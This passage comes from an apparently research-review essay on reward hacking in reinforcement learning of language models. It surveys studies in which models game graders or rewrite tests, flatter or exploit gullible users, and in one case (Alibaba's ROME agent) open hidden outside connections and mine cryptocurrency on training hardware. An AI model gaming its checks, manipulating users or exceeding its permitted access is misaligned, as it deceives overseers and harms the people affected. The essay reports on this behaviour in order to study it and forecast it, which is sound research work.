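The first row describes two of three seeds because the third made little progress. The 14-billion-parameter runs stopped before fully converging. The two smaller models also learned the exploits, and their hidden reward in Absent Supervisor stayed near zero.

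Before RL, the models could barely play, and their two rewards were close together. The clear gap after RL therefore came from the training. But the hidden reward also rose, from −63 to 25, which is hard to reconcile with Çağatan and Zhao's claim that RL fails to improve hidden performance and can degrade it. A better description is that the models learned to move around the grid, which raised both rewards, and then settled on a strategy that earned much more of the observed reward than of the hidden one.

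Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. In Boat Race, the models immediately found the trick with the arrow and never tried a full lap. GRPO compares an attempt only with others in its group, so the trick compared well with aimless wandering. The discovery formula applies here too, with *p* as the chance of trying the intended behaviour. If *p* is close to zero, training can't reinforce that behaviour, even if its reward would be much higher.

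None of the four remedies worked. Giving credit to individual steps made no difference, because the model had no good steps to credit. A longer record of past moves didn't help. A prompt that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. A small bonus for more varied output had no effect on the exploits, and a larger one made the models incoherent.

These results are seriously limited because the prompts listed the possible moves but never stated the goal, so the models couldn't know that they should complete laps. When Çağatan and Zhao stated the goal to a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, without training it, its hidden reward in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22, out of about 45. They don't report the same test for the models they trained. Their training experiment therefore shows that RL can lock a model into the first strategy that earns reward.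 Wong and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that a model will learn to cheat on a task after being told what the task is.

Small models can also make mistakes that look like hacks. In a third grid, Island Navigation, the two rewards are identical, so there is nothing to exploit, but models of up to 7 billion parameters still learned to walk into the water, which ends the episode. They apparently mistook the water for the goal, and RL reinforced the mistake because dying early avoids the small penalty for each further step. GPT-5-mini scored almost the maximum without any training on the task, so a frontier model that understands the grid better would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

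### Agents with real tools

Letting models use external tools brings training a step closer to frontier practice. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia or the web. They used GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that estimates expected reward with a separate model instead of a group average. The required format included a search. A correct answer in that format earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0.2 or 0.3.

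Yang and colleagues then gave the trained models harmful requests, such as how to launder money. In ordinary use, the models refused about as often as before RL, with refusal scores of 92.5% against 91.8% for Qwen and 97.1% against 96.2% for Llama. The researchers also made the models begin with a search, for example by starting their response with "I need to search for more information". The original Qwen model tended to search for something harmless, such as the legal consequences of money laundering, while the RL-trained version made several searches for how to launder money. The safety score for search queries fell by as much as 69% relative to the original models.

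The models learned from harmless training questions to write queries that closely match the request, and they did the same with harmful requests. This is not reward hacking, because they earned their reward by doing what the designers wanted. The discovery formula sets no limit on this kind of failure, because the models did not discover the harmful behaviour in training. Rewarding one behaviour can make a related one more likely, even if the related one never occurs in training.

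Most of the effect appeared only when the researchers forced a search, but the trained Llama model made harmful web queries in 57.1% of cases without any trigger. Each of the 16 training configurations had only one seed, although all of them had results in the same direction. The tasks were also short, with at most two searches per question under PPO and four under GRPO.

*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's technical report on ROME, describes much more alarming behaviour in a more realistic setting. ROME is an open agent built on a Qwen3 model and trained to write software and operate a computer through a terminal. The company's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and patterns that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but when they compared the alerts with their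 training logs, the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. In one case the agent had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, and in others it had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. None of this was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

The engineers attribute the behaviour to RL, calling it an "instrumental side effect" of using tools under optimisation, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The logs show that the agent took these actions, which is important in itself. However, the report gives no rates, no comparison with the same model before RL, and no indication that mining or outside connections earned any reward. A behaviour that training was reinforcing would normally become more common, but the alerts came and went across several runs with no clear pattern over time. The model may have already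 taken such actions occasionally before RL, with so many attempts making them visible.

ROME may also have learned some of this from other models. Before RL, the published recipe trains the model on about 300 billion tokens of agent behaviour recorded from stronger models, including Claude and a 480-billion-parameter Qwen model. The report doesn't show that these recordings contained mining or hidden connections, but because ROME was trained on them, we can't infer from it what RL alone would have produced.

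### From short answers to long tasks

Wong and colleagues' result is the strongest evidence here of unaided discovery, but the hack involved fits into a single short answer. Longer tasks should make elaborate hacks harder to find by luck and simple ones easier. If a hack needs four particular actions in a row, and the model has a 1-in-10 chance of taking each at the right moment, it has a 1-in-10,000 chance of completing the hack. If a single action is enough, and the model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of taking it at each of 50 steps, about 5% of rollouts will contain the hack.

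Long tasks also reduce the number of rollouts a researcher can run. According to *Let It Flow*, which cites earlier work, generating rollouts often accounts for about 70% of the cost of RL, and a rollout with tools can last hundreds of seconds. An outside team that moves from single answers to long tasks will usually run fewer rollouts and so be less likely to find any given hack.

Once the model has found a hack, a long rollout can weaken the training signal for it. GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. The version that Yang and colleagues use also averages over the attempt's length, so a token in a 50,000-token rollout carries one-fiftieth of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token answer. It therefore reinforces a brief hack in a long rollout less than a redefined test function that makes up much of a short program, and it reinforces the irrelevant steps in that rollout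 as strongly as the hack.

The largest difference may be that a capable agent can search for a loophole within a single rollout, by opening the test files, reading error messages and reasoning about what the grader checks, instead of relying on luck. OpenAI's models did something close to this when they planned hacks in their chains of thought. Wong and colleagues' model had no files to inspect and no written reasoning before its answer, so its 0.09% starting rate is a poor estimate of how often a frontier agent would try a hack. It would be more direct to sample many long rollouts from the frontier model before its RL begins and count the attempts, but only the companies can do this for closed models.

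## How much does the length of training matter?

A model that finds a hack once may not go on to use it often. RL has to reinforce the hack first, and a short experiment can end while the hack is still rare but becoming more common. How long a run needs to be depends on how often the model hacks at the start and how quickly training increases that rate.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose that a model hacks in a share *p* of its rollouts. Its odds of hacking are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a 20% hacking rate means odds of 0.25. The simplest assumption is that every training step adds the same amount, *k*, to the logarithm of these odds. If the hacking rate starts at *p*₀, half of rollouts will hack after:

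onset = ln((1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀) / *k*

With *k* = 0.05, a model that starts by hacking once in 100 rollouts reaches onset after about 92 steps. A model that starts at once in 10,000 needs about 184. Their hacking rates along the way would be:

| Training step | Starting rate 1 in 100 | Starting rate 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 150 | 95% | 15% |
| 200 | 99.6% | 69% |

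Someone who stopped both runs at step 100 would see hacking take over in one and almost no hacking in the other, even though both models are learning to hack at the same speed.

Each tenfold cut in the starting rate delays onset by only ln(10)/*k*, or 46 steps. A hack that starts at 1 in a million would take over after about 276 steps, provided the run has enough rollouts for the hack to appear. A 200-step experiment would miss that takeover, but a run of several thousand steps would have plenty of time for it.

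Some evidence fits the general direction of the model's predictions. In *Countdown-Code*, the more examples of hacking models saw before RL, the earlier they reached onset. The assumption of a constant *k* fits the evidence much less well.

### Why growth speeds up, slows down or reverses

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides a test that takes little compute. The company asked Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded stories that contained a particular word. Using the word is a planted hack that anyone can check for exactly. The last column of the table below gives the value of *k* that would produce each result under the simple model.

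| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before RL | Steps to reach 50% | Implied *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

The last column varies, so *k* is not constant. The rarest word grew about a quarter as fast as the two most common ones, probably because GRPO can reinforce a hack only in groups that contain one. At a hacking rate of 1 in 1,000, about 98% of groups of 16 contain none, so early growth is slow and depends heavily on luck.

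These numbers are rough. The three lowest starting rates match one, two and three appearances in 640 stories, and if they came from counts that small, the true order of those words could easily be different. "Tuesday" also fits badly into a forest story, and the model had to tell a different kind of story to include it.

In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect found that hacking spread faster when the model had little to gain from honest effort. The company secretly rewarded the word "silver" while also scoring the model on openly stated writing rules, and changed only how the rules were scored. When the model had to satisfy every rule to score anything, which it almost never did, the word reached half of responses after 38 steps. When the only scored rule was so easy that the model satisfied it from the start, reaching that level took 47 steps. When the model could steadily improve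 its score by following the rules, it took 77 steps.

Growth can also reverse. The models in *From Rebound to Remedy* tried to rewrite the test function in a large fraction of rollouts from the first step. Most attempts failed because the models wrote tests that their own solutions could not pass. The models then turned to honest solutions, made too little progress, and went back to rewriting the tests, this time in a way that worked. A researcher who counted attempts at the start would have greatly overestimated *p*₀, and one who stopped during the honest phase would have thought the problem had gone away.

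Longer training doesn't always bring more hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that extending runs of Qwen3-4B from 400 to 800 steps on an easier set of programming problems left hacking rates almost unchanged. Under the simple model, hacking eventually takes over if *k* is positive, but *k* may be close to zero when the language model can solve most problems honestly.

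### Forecasting onset before the run

*SimHack*, from researchers at Google and the University of Illinois, replaces the constant *k* with growth rates learned from earlier runs. The researchers recorded 325 RL runs under 33 training recipes, with more than 19 million rollouts. They used LeetCode problems with two loopholes. One let the model write its own test function, as in Wong and colleagues' experiment, and the other let it pass by memorising the examples shown in the prompt. How often a model hacked before training did not determine when hacking would take over. A model that hacked more at the start sometimes took much longer to reach onset, and the same starting model reached it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts per problem.

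To forecast a run, the simulator tracks the chance of each kind of answer on each problem, and ignores the model's weights entirely:

1. The researchers sample the target model before RL, 1,024 times per problem for the first loophole, and record how often it solves the problem, hacks, or does neither.
2. The simulator converts these frequencies into log-odds, which serve as the starting point.
3. For each simulated training step, it selects the problems that the recipe would use and draws random outcomes for them from the current probabilities.
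4. It scores each outcome against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
5. It uses these scores to change the log-odds of hacking and of honest success on every problem, including problems that were not in the batch.
6. It repeats the process to the end of the run and notes the onset. One hundred simulated runs give a range of likely onset times.

Step 5 contains the learned part. If Δ is how far training has already shifted the log-odds of a behaviour on a problem, the next push is:

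push = *A* × Δ + *b*

The term *b* shifts the log-odds by a given amount, and *A* strengthens or weakens the shift so far. Both depend on the outcomes just drawn, and the simulator smooths their effects over recent steps. If *A* were zero and *b* constant, the log-odds would rise by the same amount each step, as in the simple model. The researchers fit the simulator to recorded runs to estimate how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on each of the others.

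Their main experiment is the most direct test so far of whether a small model can predict the timing of hacking in a larger one. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of Qwen3-0.6B, all with the same recipe, and used it to forecast when Qwen3-4B would hack under eight recipes, each of which they had run ten times. For comparison, they also used five of the larger model's real runs to predict the other five.

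| Method | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator fitted on the 0.6-billion-parameter model | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of the 4-billion-parameter model | 23.5% | 0.67 |

A simulation can estimate onset more accurately than real runs because onset varies so much between seeds that the median of five runs is noisy. This variation may be the more important finding for anyone who has trained a stand-in only once or twice. Even with the right model and recipe, estimates from a handful of runs were off by almost a quarter on average.

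One of the eight recipes had a lower learning rate, and both methods predicted its onset with zero error. Its runs probably never reached onset, in which case the researchers' rule would have assigned every run the final step. Without that recipe, the simulator is still more accurate, with an average error of 12.9% against 26.9% for the five real runs. It was only slightly better at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, scoring 0.079 against 0.083 (lower is better). A developer who wants to stop safely before hacking takes over needs this early figure more than the median.

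The smaller model supplied only the growth dynamics. The starting point came from about a million answers sampled from the larger model, roughly 20 times as many as that model generated in a typical training run. Outsiders usually can't do this sampling (step 1) on a frontier model. The simulator's learned quantities are also specific to particular problems, so it can't make forecasts for a new environment.

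Rare hacks remain difficult to forecast even with a million samples. If the model never hacks on a problem in 1,024 attempts, the simulator assigns a small positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. In the simple model with *k* = 0.05, setting that probability to 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000 would move onset by 92 steps. The forecast for an unseen hack could therefore depend largely on an arbitrary choice of probability.

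These results come from two loopholes and one family of models, the largest with 4 billion parameters. The main test used only the first loophole. The models wrote single short answers with their reasoning mode off, and training changed only a small set of added weights (LoRA). The success is good evidence that onset in one small model can predict onset in a model from the same family about seven times its size. An agent with tools and hundreds of times as many parameters could learn to hack in ways that don't fit these three categories of answer.

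For developers, the simulator may be most useful for choosing training recipes. The researchers used it to pick four new orderings of the same problems, then tested them with real training. Hacking began 96.6% later on average than with four standard orderings. Putting easy problems first, which is common, led to earlier hacking than many alternatives. The researchers suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks. A statement such as "the model did not hack in 200 steps" therefore means little without the learning rate and the order of the problems.

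### Signs that come before hacking

A model may learn what its grader checks before it starts exploiting those checks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) looked for this by training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an open programming model, with GRPO on competition problems. The tests were open to the same three hacks as Anthropic's environments, but the prompts didn't mention them. The researchers measured the true reward with a second, complete set of tests that they never used in training.

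Beigi and colleagues showed the model the same set of solutions at intervals during training and asked whether each solution was correct, whether the grader would accept it, and what weakness in the grader it exploited, if any. Two other language models scored the answers. The model's scores passed the researchers' threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, about step 47 for predicting the grader's decision, and about step 103 for explaining the exploit.

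They combined these into a joint score, the share of known hacks for which the model did well on all three questions. (They call the combined ability PRIME, which is unrelated to the company Prime Intellect.) The joint score passed 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began about 40 steps later, near step 164. The ability to predict the grader had appeared earlier, about 117 steps before sustained hacking. "Sustained hacking" means hacking in at least 25% of rollouts at two consecutive checks, which marks an earlier point than the 50% that *SimHack* uses for onset.

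The exact lead depends on these thresholds, and the researchers call 0.35 descriptive. Their comparison between checkpoints is more convincing. Among checkpoints where the model hacked in less than 5% of rollouts, the hacking rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low joint score and 37% for those with a high one. Checkpoints with a low joint score where the model already hacked in 15–30% of rollouts reached only 25%. In the growth model, the current hacking rate gives the position on the curve, and the joint score helps predict how steep the next part will be. However, the 200 checkpoints come from far fewer runs, so they are not all independent.

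The same study shows how much a model's history can shorten the time to takeover. At step 180, when the model was hacking in about 40% of rollouts, the researchers switched a copy to the true reward. Its hacking rate fell to 3%, but the joint score barely changed. After 80 steps on the true reward, they switched the copy back to the faulty tests, and it returned to sustained hacking in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The copy's higher starting rate of hacking can't explain this difference by itself. If the model had originally learned to hack as fast as it relearned, a delay of 164 steps would imply a starting rate of about 1 in 150 million, far too rare for it to have found the hack in such a short run.

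This complicates comparisons with frontier training, because a frontier model may have learned a hack in one environment and lost the habit after its developer repaired the tests. It could hack no more than a fresh open model when its next round of RL begins, yet take up hacking several times faster. The joint score might reveal the difference, but measuring it requires examples of the hack, so it works only for known hacks.

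### What performance curves can predict

Ordinary performance under RL is easier to forecast. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured *L*, the share of test problems that a model gets wrong, and found that it follows a power law in the amount of computation *C*:

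ln *L* = −*s*(*N*) × ln *C* + *E*(*N*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *E* sets the starting level, and *s* measures how quickly errors fall. If *s* is 0.1, ten times the computation cuts errors by about 21%. Larger models have a larger *s*, but the benefit levels off:

*s*(*N*) = *s*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*)

Tan and colleagues fitted this to mathematics training on models of up to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how efficiently the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. They could also predict the later steps of a run from its early ones. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

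Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, went much further in length. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours, the same number that DeepSeek used for the RL of R1-Zero, though on newer hardware. An S-shaped curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*mid/*C*)^*B*)

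*R* is the share of problems solved, *R*₀ is its starting value, and *A* is its ceiling. *C*mid is the amount of computation at which *R* is halfway from *R*₀ to *A*, and *B* sets the steepness of the curve.

This curve resembles the growth model for hacking, but if it starts at 0 and has a ceiling of 1, the log-odds of success rise with the *logarithm* of computation, whereas the log-odds of hacking in the growth model rise with the number of steps. Each equal gain in the log-odds of success therefore requires multiplying computation by the same factor, and hacking can become the dominant behavior while honest performance barely changes.

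A smooth curve can also hide the early growth of a hack. In the earlier example with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, hacking adds less than 2 percentage points to the measured success rate in the first 100 steps, then reaches 69% by step 200. A curve fitted to the first 100 steps would not predict that rise. If the test problems use the same faulty check as training, the rise may even look like better performance.

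Ordinary performance is also harder to predict in the domains where most studies of hacking take place. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that fitted curves extrapolated reliably to twice the computation in mathematics, but less well in coding and planning. They attribute much of RL's effect to changes in how often a model chooses each strategy it already has. On one programming problem, all 16 answers sampled before RL compared every pair of positions. After 200 steps of RL on mathematics, 11 of 16 used a faster binary search.

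Cheng and colleagues' theory could explain why a hack might win such a contest. Under simplifying assumptions, if two strategies both earn full reward on a problem, RL on that problem doesn't change their relative frequencies. But on related problems, RL favours the strategies that earned reward across the most training problems. They studied honest reasoning, but by the same logic RL would favour a hack that fools every test over honest methods that each work on only some problems. An average score would not reveal this.

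Performance curves still help indirectly. If honest performance levels off well below its ceiling, hacking can still earn extra reward, and Prime Intellect's experiments suggest that it then spreads faster. To predict the onset of hacking, researchers need to measure it directly, with enough samples to detect low rates, and plot its log-odds over time. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% is too small to see on an ordinary graph, but in the simple model it is as large a step towards takeover as a rise from 1% to about 9%.

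### Runs of a thousand steps or more

There is little recent evidence from long open runs, and it is mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), the clearest case of a late failure, describes an agent that learned to answer questions by searching, with separate points for searching, citing sources and following the required format. Training reward and accuracy on held-out questions rose together early on, then diverged permanently at step 1,302. Accuracy had already fallen from 26.8% to 19.9% by step 1,000, while the reward stood at about 0.50. The model had learned to earn points for good research habits without getting the answers right. Someone who ran the same experiment for only 200 steps could easily have missed this.

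*ViCo* (2026) extended training to 2,000 steps, twice its normal length, for a model that writes code to reproduce charts. The training reward and the scores from an independent judge, GPT-4o, moved together, except that the judge's score fell slightly after step 1,500, from 3.6 to 3.5. This is one run on one task, and the comparison would not reveal a hack that GPT-4o also scored highly.

The difference between these two runs may be due more to their rewards than to their length. The search agent's designers had divided its reward in a way that let it, from the first training step, earn points without a correct answer. Extra training gave it more time to find these easier points, and doubling its maximum response length at step 1,416 did not help.

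## Does reward hacking grow or shrink with model size?

Published experiments have produced conflicting results on how reward hacking changes with model size. It fell as models got larger in one set-up, rose in another and barely changed in a third. Some of the conflict arises because studies measure different things: a model's ability to find and carry out a hack, its tendency to use a hack when one is available, or the gap between its proxy reward and its true reward.

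The gap between proxy score and true score can shrink with model size even when the larger model hacks a larger share of the tasks it can't solve. Suppose a small model solves 30 out of 100 programming tasks honestly and hacks the tests on 20 of the other 70. Its proxy score is 50 and its true score is 30, so the gap is 20 points. A larger model solves 80 honestly and hacks 10 of the remaining 20, so its gap is only 10 points. But it hacks half of the tasks it can't solve, while the small model hacks only 29% of them. The larger model still may not be more inclined to cheat, since the small one might have hacked its other 50 unsolved tasks too if it had been able to.

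### Early work on capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave an early reason to expect more hacking from more capable agents. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents in simulated environments with slightly wrong rewards and varied the agents' capability in several ways, including network size and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and sometimes the change was abrupt. In a traffic simulation that rewarded high average speed, the more capable agents learned to keep motorway traffic fast by stopping other cars from joining, and tests on weaker agents would have given no warning of this.

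Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found a smoother pattern in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they trained models to please a reward model, which is a network that predicts human preferences, and used a larger reward model as the measure of true reward. Under RL, the true reward followed this formula:

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

*R* is the gain in true reward, and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model from its starting point. The coefficient *α* sets the size of the early gains, and *β* sets how quickly further optimisation reduces them. True reward peaks where log *d* = *α*/*β* − 1, then falls even as the proxy reward keeps rising.

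With illustrative values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, the peak comes at a KL divergence of about 20, and the gain has disappeared by about 148. If *β* is 0.35, the peak moves to about 41. Underestimating *β* by one eighth from a small model could therefore double the amount of optimisation that looks safe.

Gao and colleagues mainly varied the size of the reward model, and the coefficients changed smoothly with it. They also compared two sizes of the model being trained, and the larger one did not overoptimise more. Their results are better evidence about how the grader's quality affects reward hacking than about how the trained model's size does.

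Both studies differ from current agentic RL in ways that matter for this question. Pan and colleagues' agents learned each task from scratch, whereas a language model starts RL with general knowledge and usually some safety training. Larger models tend to have more of that knowledge and to respond differently to the safety training. Gao and colleagues' models drifted gradually towards text that a reward model overrated. A coding agent can instead find one loophole that works on every task, so its true reward may not follow a smooth curve.

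### The same grading errors at three sizes

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to varying only model size. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using the same prompts and training settings. Each question had a rubric listing what a good answer should contain. GPT-4o-mini decided which rubric items to credit, and the credit was the reward. A panel of three stronger models graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but their grades were not used in training.

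The researchers compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked at the items that GPT-4o-mini had newly begun to credit:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited items that all three panel models reject) / (weight of all newly credited items)

The rate started near 39% at every model size and rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training, so more than quadrupling the model's size made almost no difference. Replacing the grader had a much larger effect. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate stayed between 15% and 21% during training and showed no upward trend.

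This makes sense given the mistakes the models exploited. GPT-4o-mini gave credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, or mentioned the right topic without making the required claim. Exploiting these mistakes doesn't require a clever answer, so the smallest model was already capable enough.

Yet by another measure, the larger models hacked less. All three sizes reached similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the panel scored the larger ones higher, so their gap between proxy and true reward was smaller. The larger models learned more that deserved credit, while the undeserved share of new credit was similar across sizes. The same three runs can therefore support either the claim that hacking shrinks with size or the claim that size makes no difference.

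Each model size was run with only one seed. The panel's scores also measure quality only as the rubric defines it. In the 7-billion-parameter run with the stronger grader, the same three judges compared answers without a rubric and preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4% of prompts, partly because the trained model's answers were longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues don't report that comparison for the larger models, whose higher panel scores may therefore overstate how much better their answers were.

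### Less hacking in larger vision models

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward hacking clearly declined as model size increased. They trained Qwen3-VL models to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about a picture. One reward depended only on the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A second also checked for keywords from a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for objects in the picture, meant to reward answers based on what the picture shows. A much larger model from the same family then judged which of the trained models' outputs were hacks.

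| Reward | 2 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the output only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Form and answer keywords | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Form, answer keywords and picture keywords | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

The most common hack was refusing harmless questions, which even the smallest model could do, so the decline in hacking with size is unlikely to reflect a loss of ability. Larger models were either less inclined to use the shortcut or better at earning reward without it. RL still made many of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers worse. The judge rated 54.9% of them as worse than its pre-RL answers when the reward checked only form, and 26.4% with the best of the three rewards.

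The size effect also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate stress test, the researchers gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, the hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and at 67–68% with RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others but does not divide by their spread. The rate fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, a modification of GRPO that changes the limits on each update. A study using only GRPO or RLOO would therefore have reported no clear effect of size.

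### When larger models exploit people more

Other experiments reward a model for pleasing its users, some of whom want to hear harmful things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained this way could learn to identify gullible users and give them harmful advice while behaving normally with everyone else. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) adapted three of that paper's environments to test the effect of model size. It used GRPO to train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, five of them from the Qwen1.5 series, with three seeds for each model in each environment.

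Half of the simulated users were gullible. In one environment, the model acted as a therapist, and its instructions described these users as insecure and easily persuaded. In another, it advised people as a general assistant when they were considering something harmful for the first time, such as taking up smoking to lose weight. Its instructions didn't identify the gullible users, but those users wrote as if they wanted approval. The third environment involved political questions from users with more or less fixed views.

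A separate model scored how harmful or flattering each reply was. The researchers subtracted the average score for other users from the average for gullible ones and recorded the largest gap during training. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size, which would be +1 if the gap always increased with size and −1 if it always decreased.

| Environment | Rank correlation between size and exploitation |
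|---|---|
| Therapist | −0.84 |
| General advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

To find out why the sign changed, Eshuijs and colleagues altered the general-advice environment in stages until it resembled the therapist one. Telling the model that it was a therapist was alone enough to remove the positive correlation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users changed little by itself. Once the researchers also removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in the therapist environment. Larger models seem to respond more strongly to a clear reason for caution, which can restrain a hack, but they are also better at noticing a user's hints about what answer would please them, which can make a hack more effective.

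In the therapist environment, larger models without chat training still exploited gullible users. Two base models with 7 billion parameters, trained only on general text, did so about as much as the smallest chat models. Chat models with 7 billion parameters showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this difference to safety training, which makes harmful replies rarer and so lowers *p* in the discovery formula. But chat training also teaches a model to follow instructions, including the instruction to act as a therapist, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

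Larger models may also seem safer partly because they take longer to start exploiting users. The runs lasted 300 steps, with only 10 rollouts per step. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model treated gullible and other users alike for the first 150 steps, and would have looked safe if training had stopped there. It then changed sharply and ended up exploiting gullible users more than the two smallest Qwen models did. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models also treated both kinds of user alike at first, and nobody knows whether they would have changed in a longer run.

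### A repair that worked only on smaller models

The largest open models in these comparisons come from a study of consistency training as a repair, not a study of RL. Consistency training makes a model's outputs agree with each other. For example, the model writes several answers and is then fine-tuned on the one it is most confident in. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven such methods on model organisms with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which they had trained with SFT to have one of several faults, including reward hacking.

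Among models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, the five methods that train on newly generated answers reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion, they reduced it in none of the ten runs, and hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points. A developer who chose one of these methods after testing it on the smaller models could have increased reward hacking in a larger one.

Africa and Mani's ten runs were not independent, because they tried five methods on just two hacking models, with one seed each. If the runs had been independent, each with a 58% chance of success, all ten would fail only about once in 5,900 attempts. If all five methods tend to succeed or fail together on a given model, the result is closer to two failures, which would happen by chance about 18% of the time.

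Model family probably doesn't explain the difference. Both 70-billion-parameter models were versions of Llama 3.1, and the same methods reduced hacking by about 15 points in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Training settings are a more serious problem. For reward hacking, the researchers fine-tuned the larger models for 20 passes over the data and the smaller ones for three, although the larger ones had half the learning rate. The extra passes may have ingrained the hacking more deeply or made training on the model's own hacks more effective.

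Africa and Mani suggest that larger models may hack more coherently, so training them to be consistent strengthens the hacking. That is possible, but larger size did not make every fault harder to remove. Emergent misalignment fell in all ten runs at 70 billion parameters, compared with 61% of runs on the smaller models. Because the models learned to hack through SFT, the experiment provides no direct evidence about how often larger models would learn to hack through RL.

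### Comparisons of released models

Comparing finished models is cheaper than training new ones, and it lets researchers include frontier companies' models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a tool that reads a common data format to a complete operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked whether the features also worked together, as the instructions required. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

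Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank with capability, though it never reached zero. The paper's abstract describes this as a difference between smaller and larger models, but the analysis ranks them by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, not by parameter count.

Both cheating and poor engineering can produce a gap of this kind. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised answers to the tests, which is plainly a hack. But an agent that built each database feature properly and failed to connect them would also have a large gap. Weaker models could therefore have larger gaps even if they never tried to cheat.

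Task length also had a large effect. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Most stand-in experiments use far shorter tasks, so an improvement with model size on those may not hold on the long tasks that frontier agents now attempt.

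*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) comes closer to measuring models' tendency to cheat. It introduces eight settings in which cheating takes little skill, such as recording an invalid sale to reach a quota or inventing a summary of a missing article. Grok 4 cheated most, and the two Claude models cheated least. We can infer little about the effect of size from this ranking because the models' parameter counts are secret.

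Four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reasoning training provide a better test, because both models in a pair start from the same model and have the same number of parameters. The later model cheated more in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms, so training alone can more than double the rate at a fixed size. Averaged across models, the relative increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of the increase came from greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a complicated task to have a chance to cheat.

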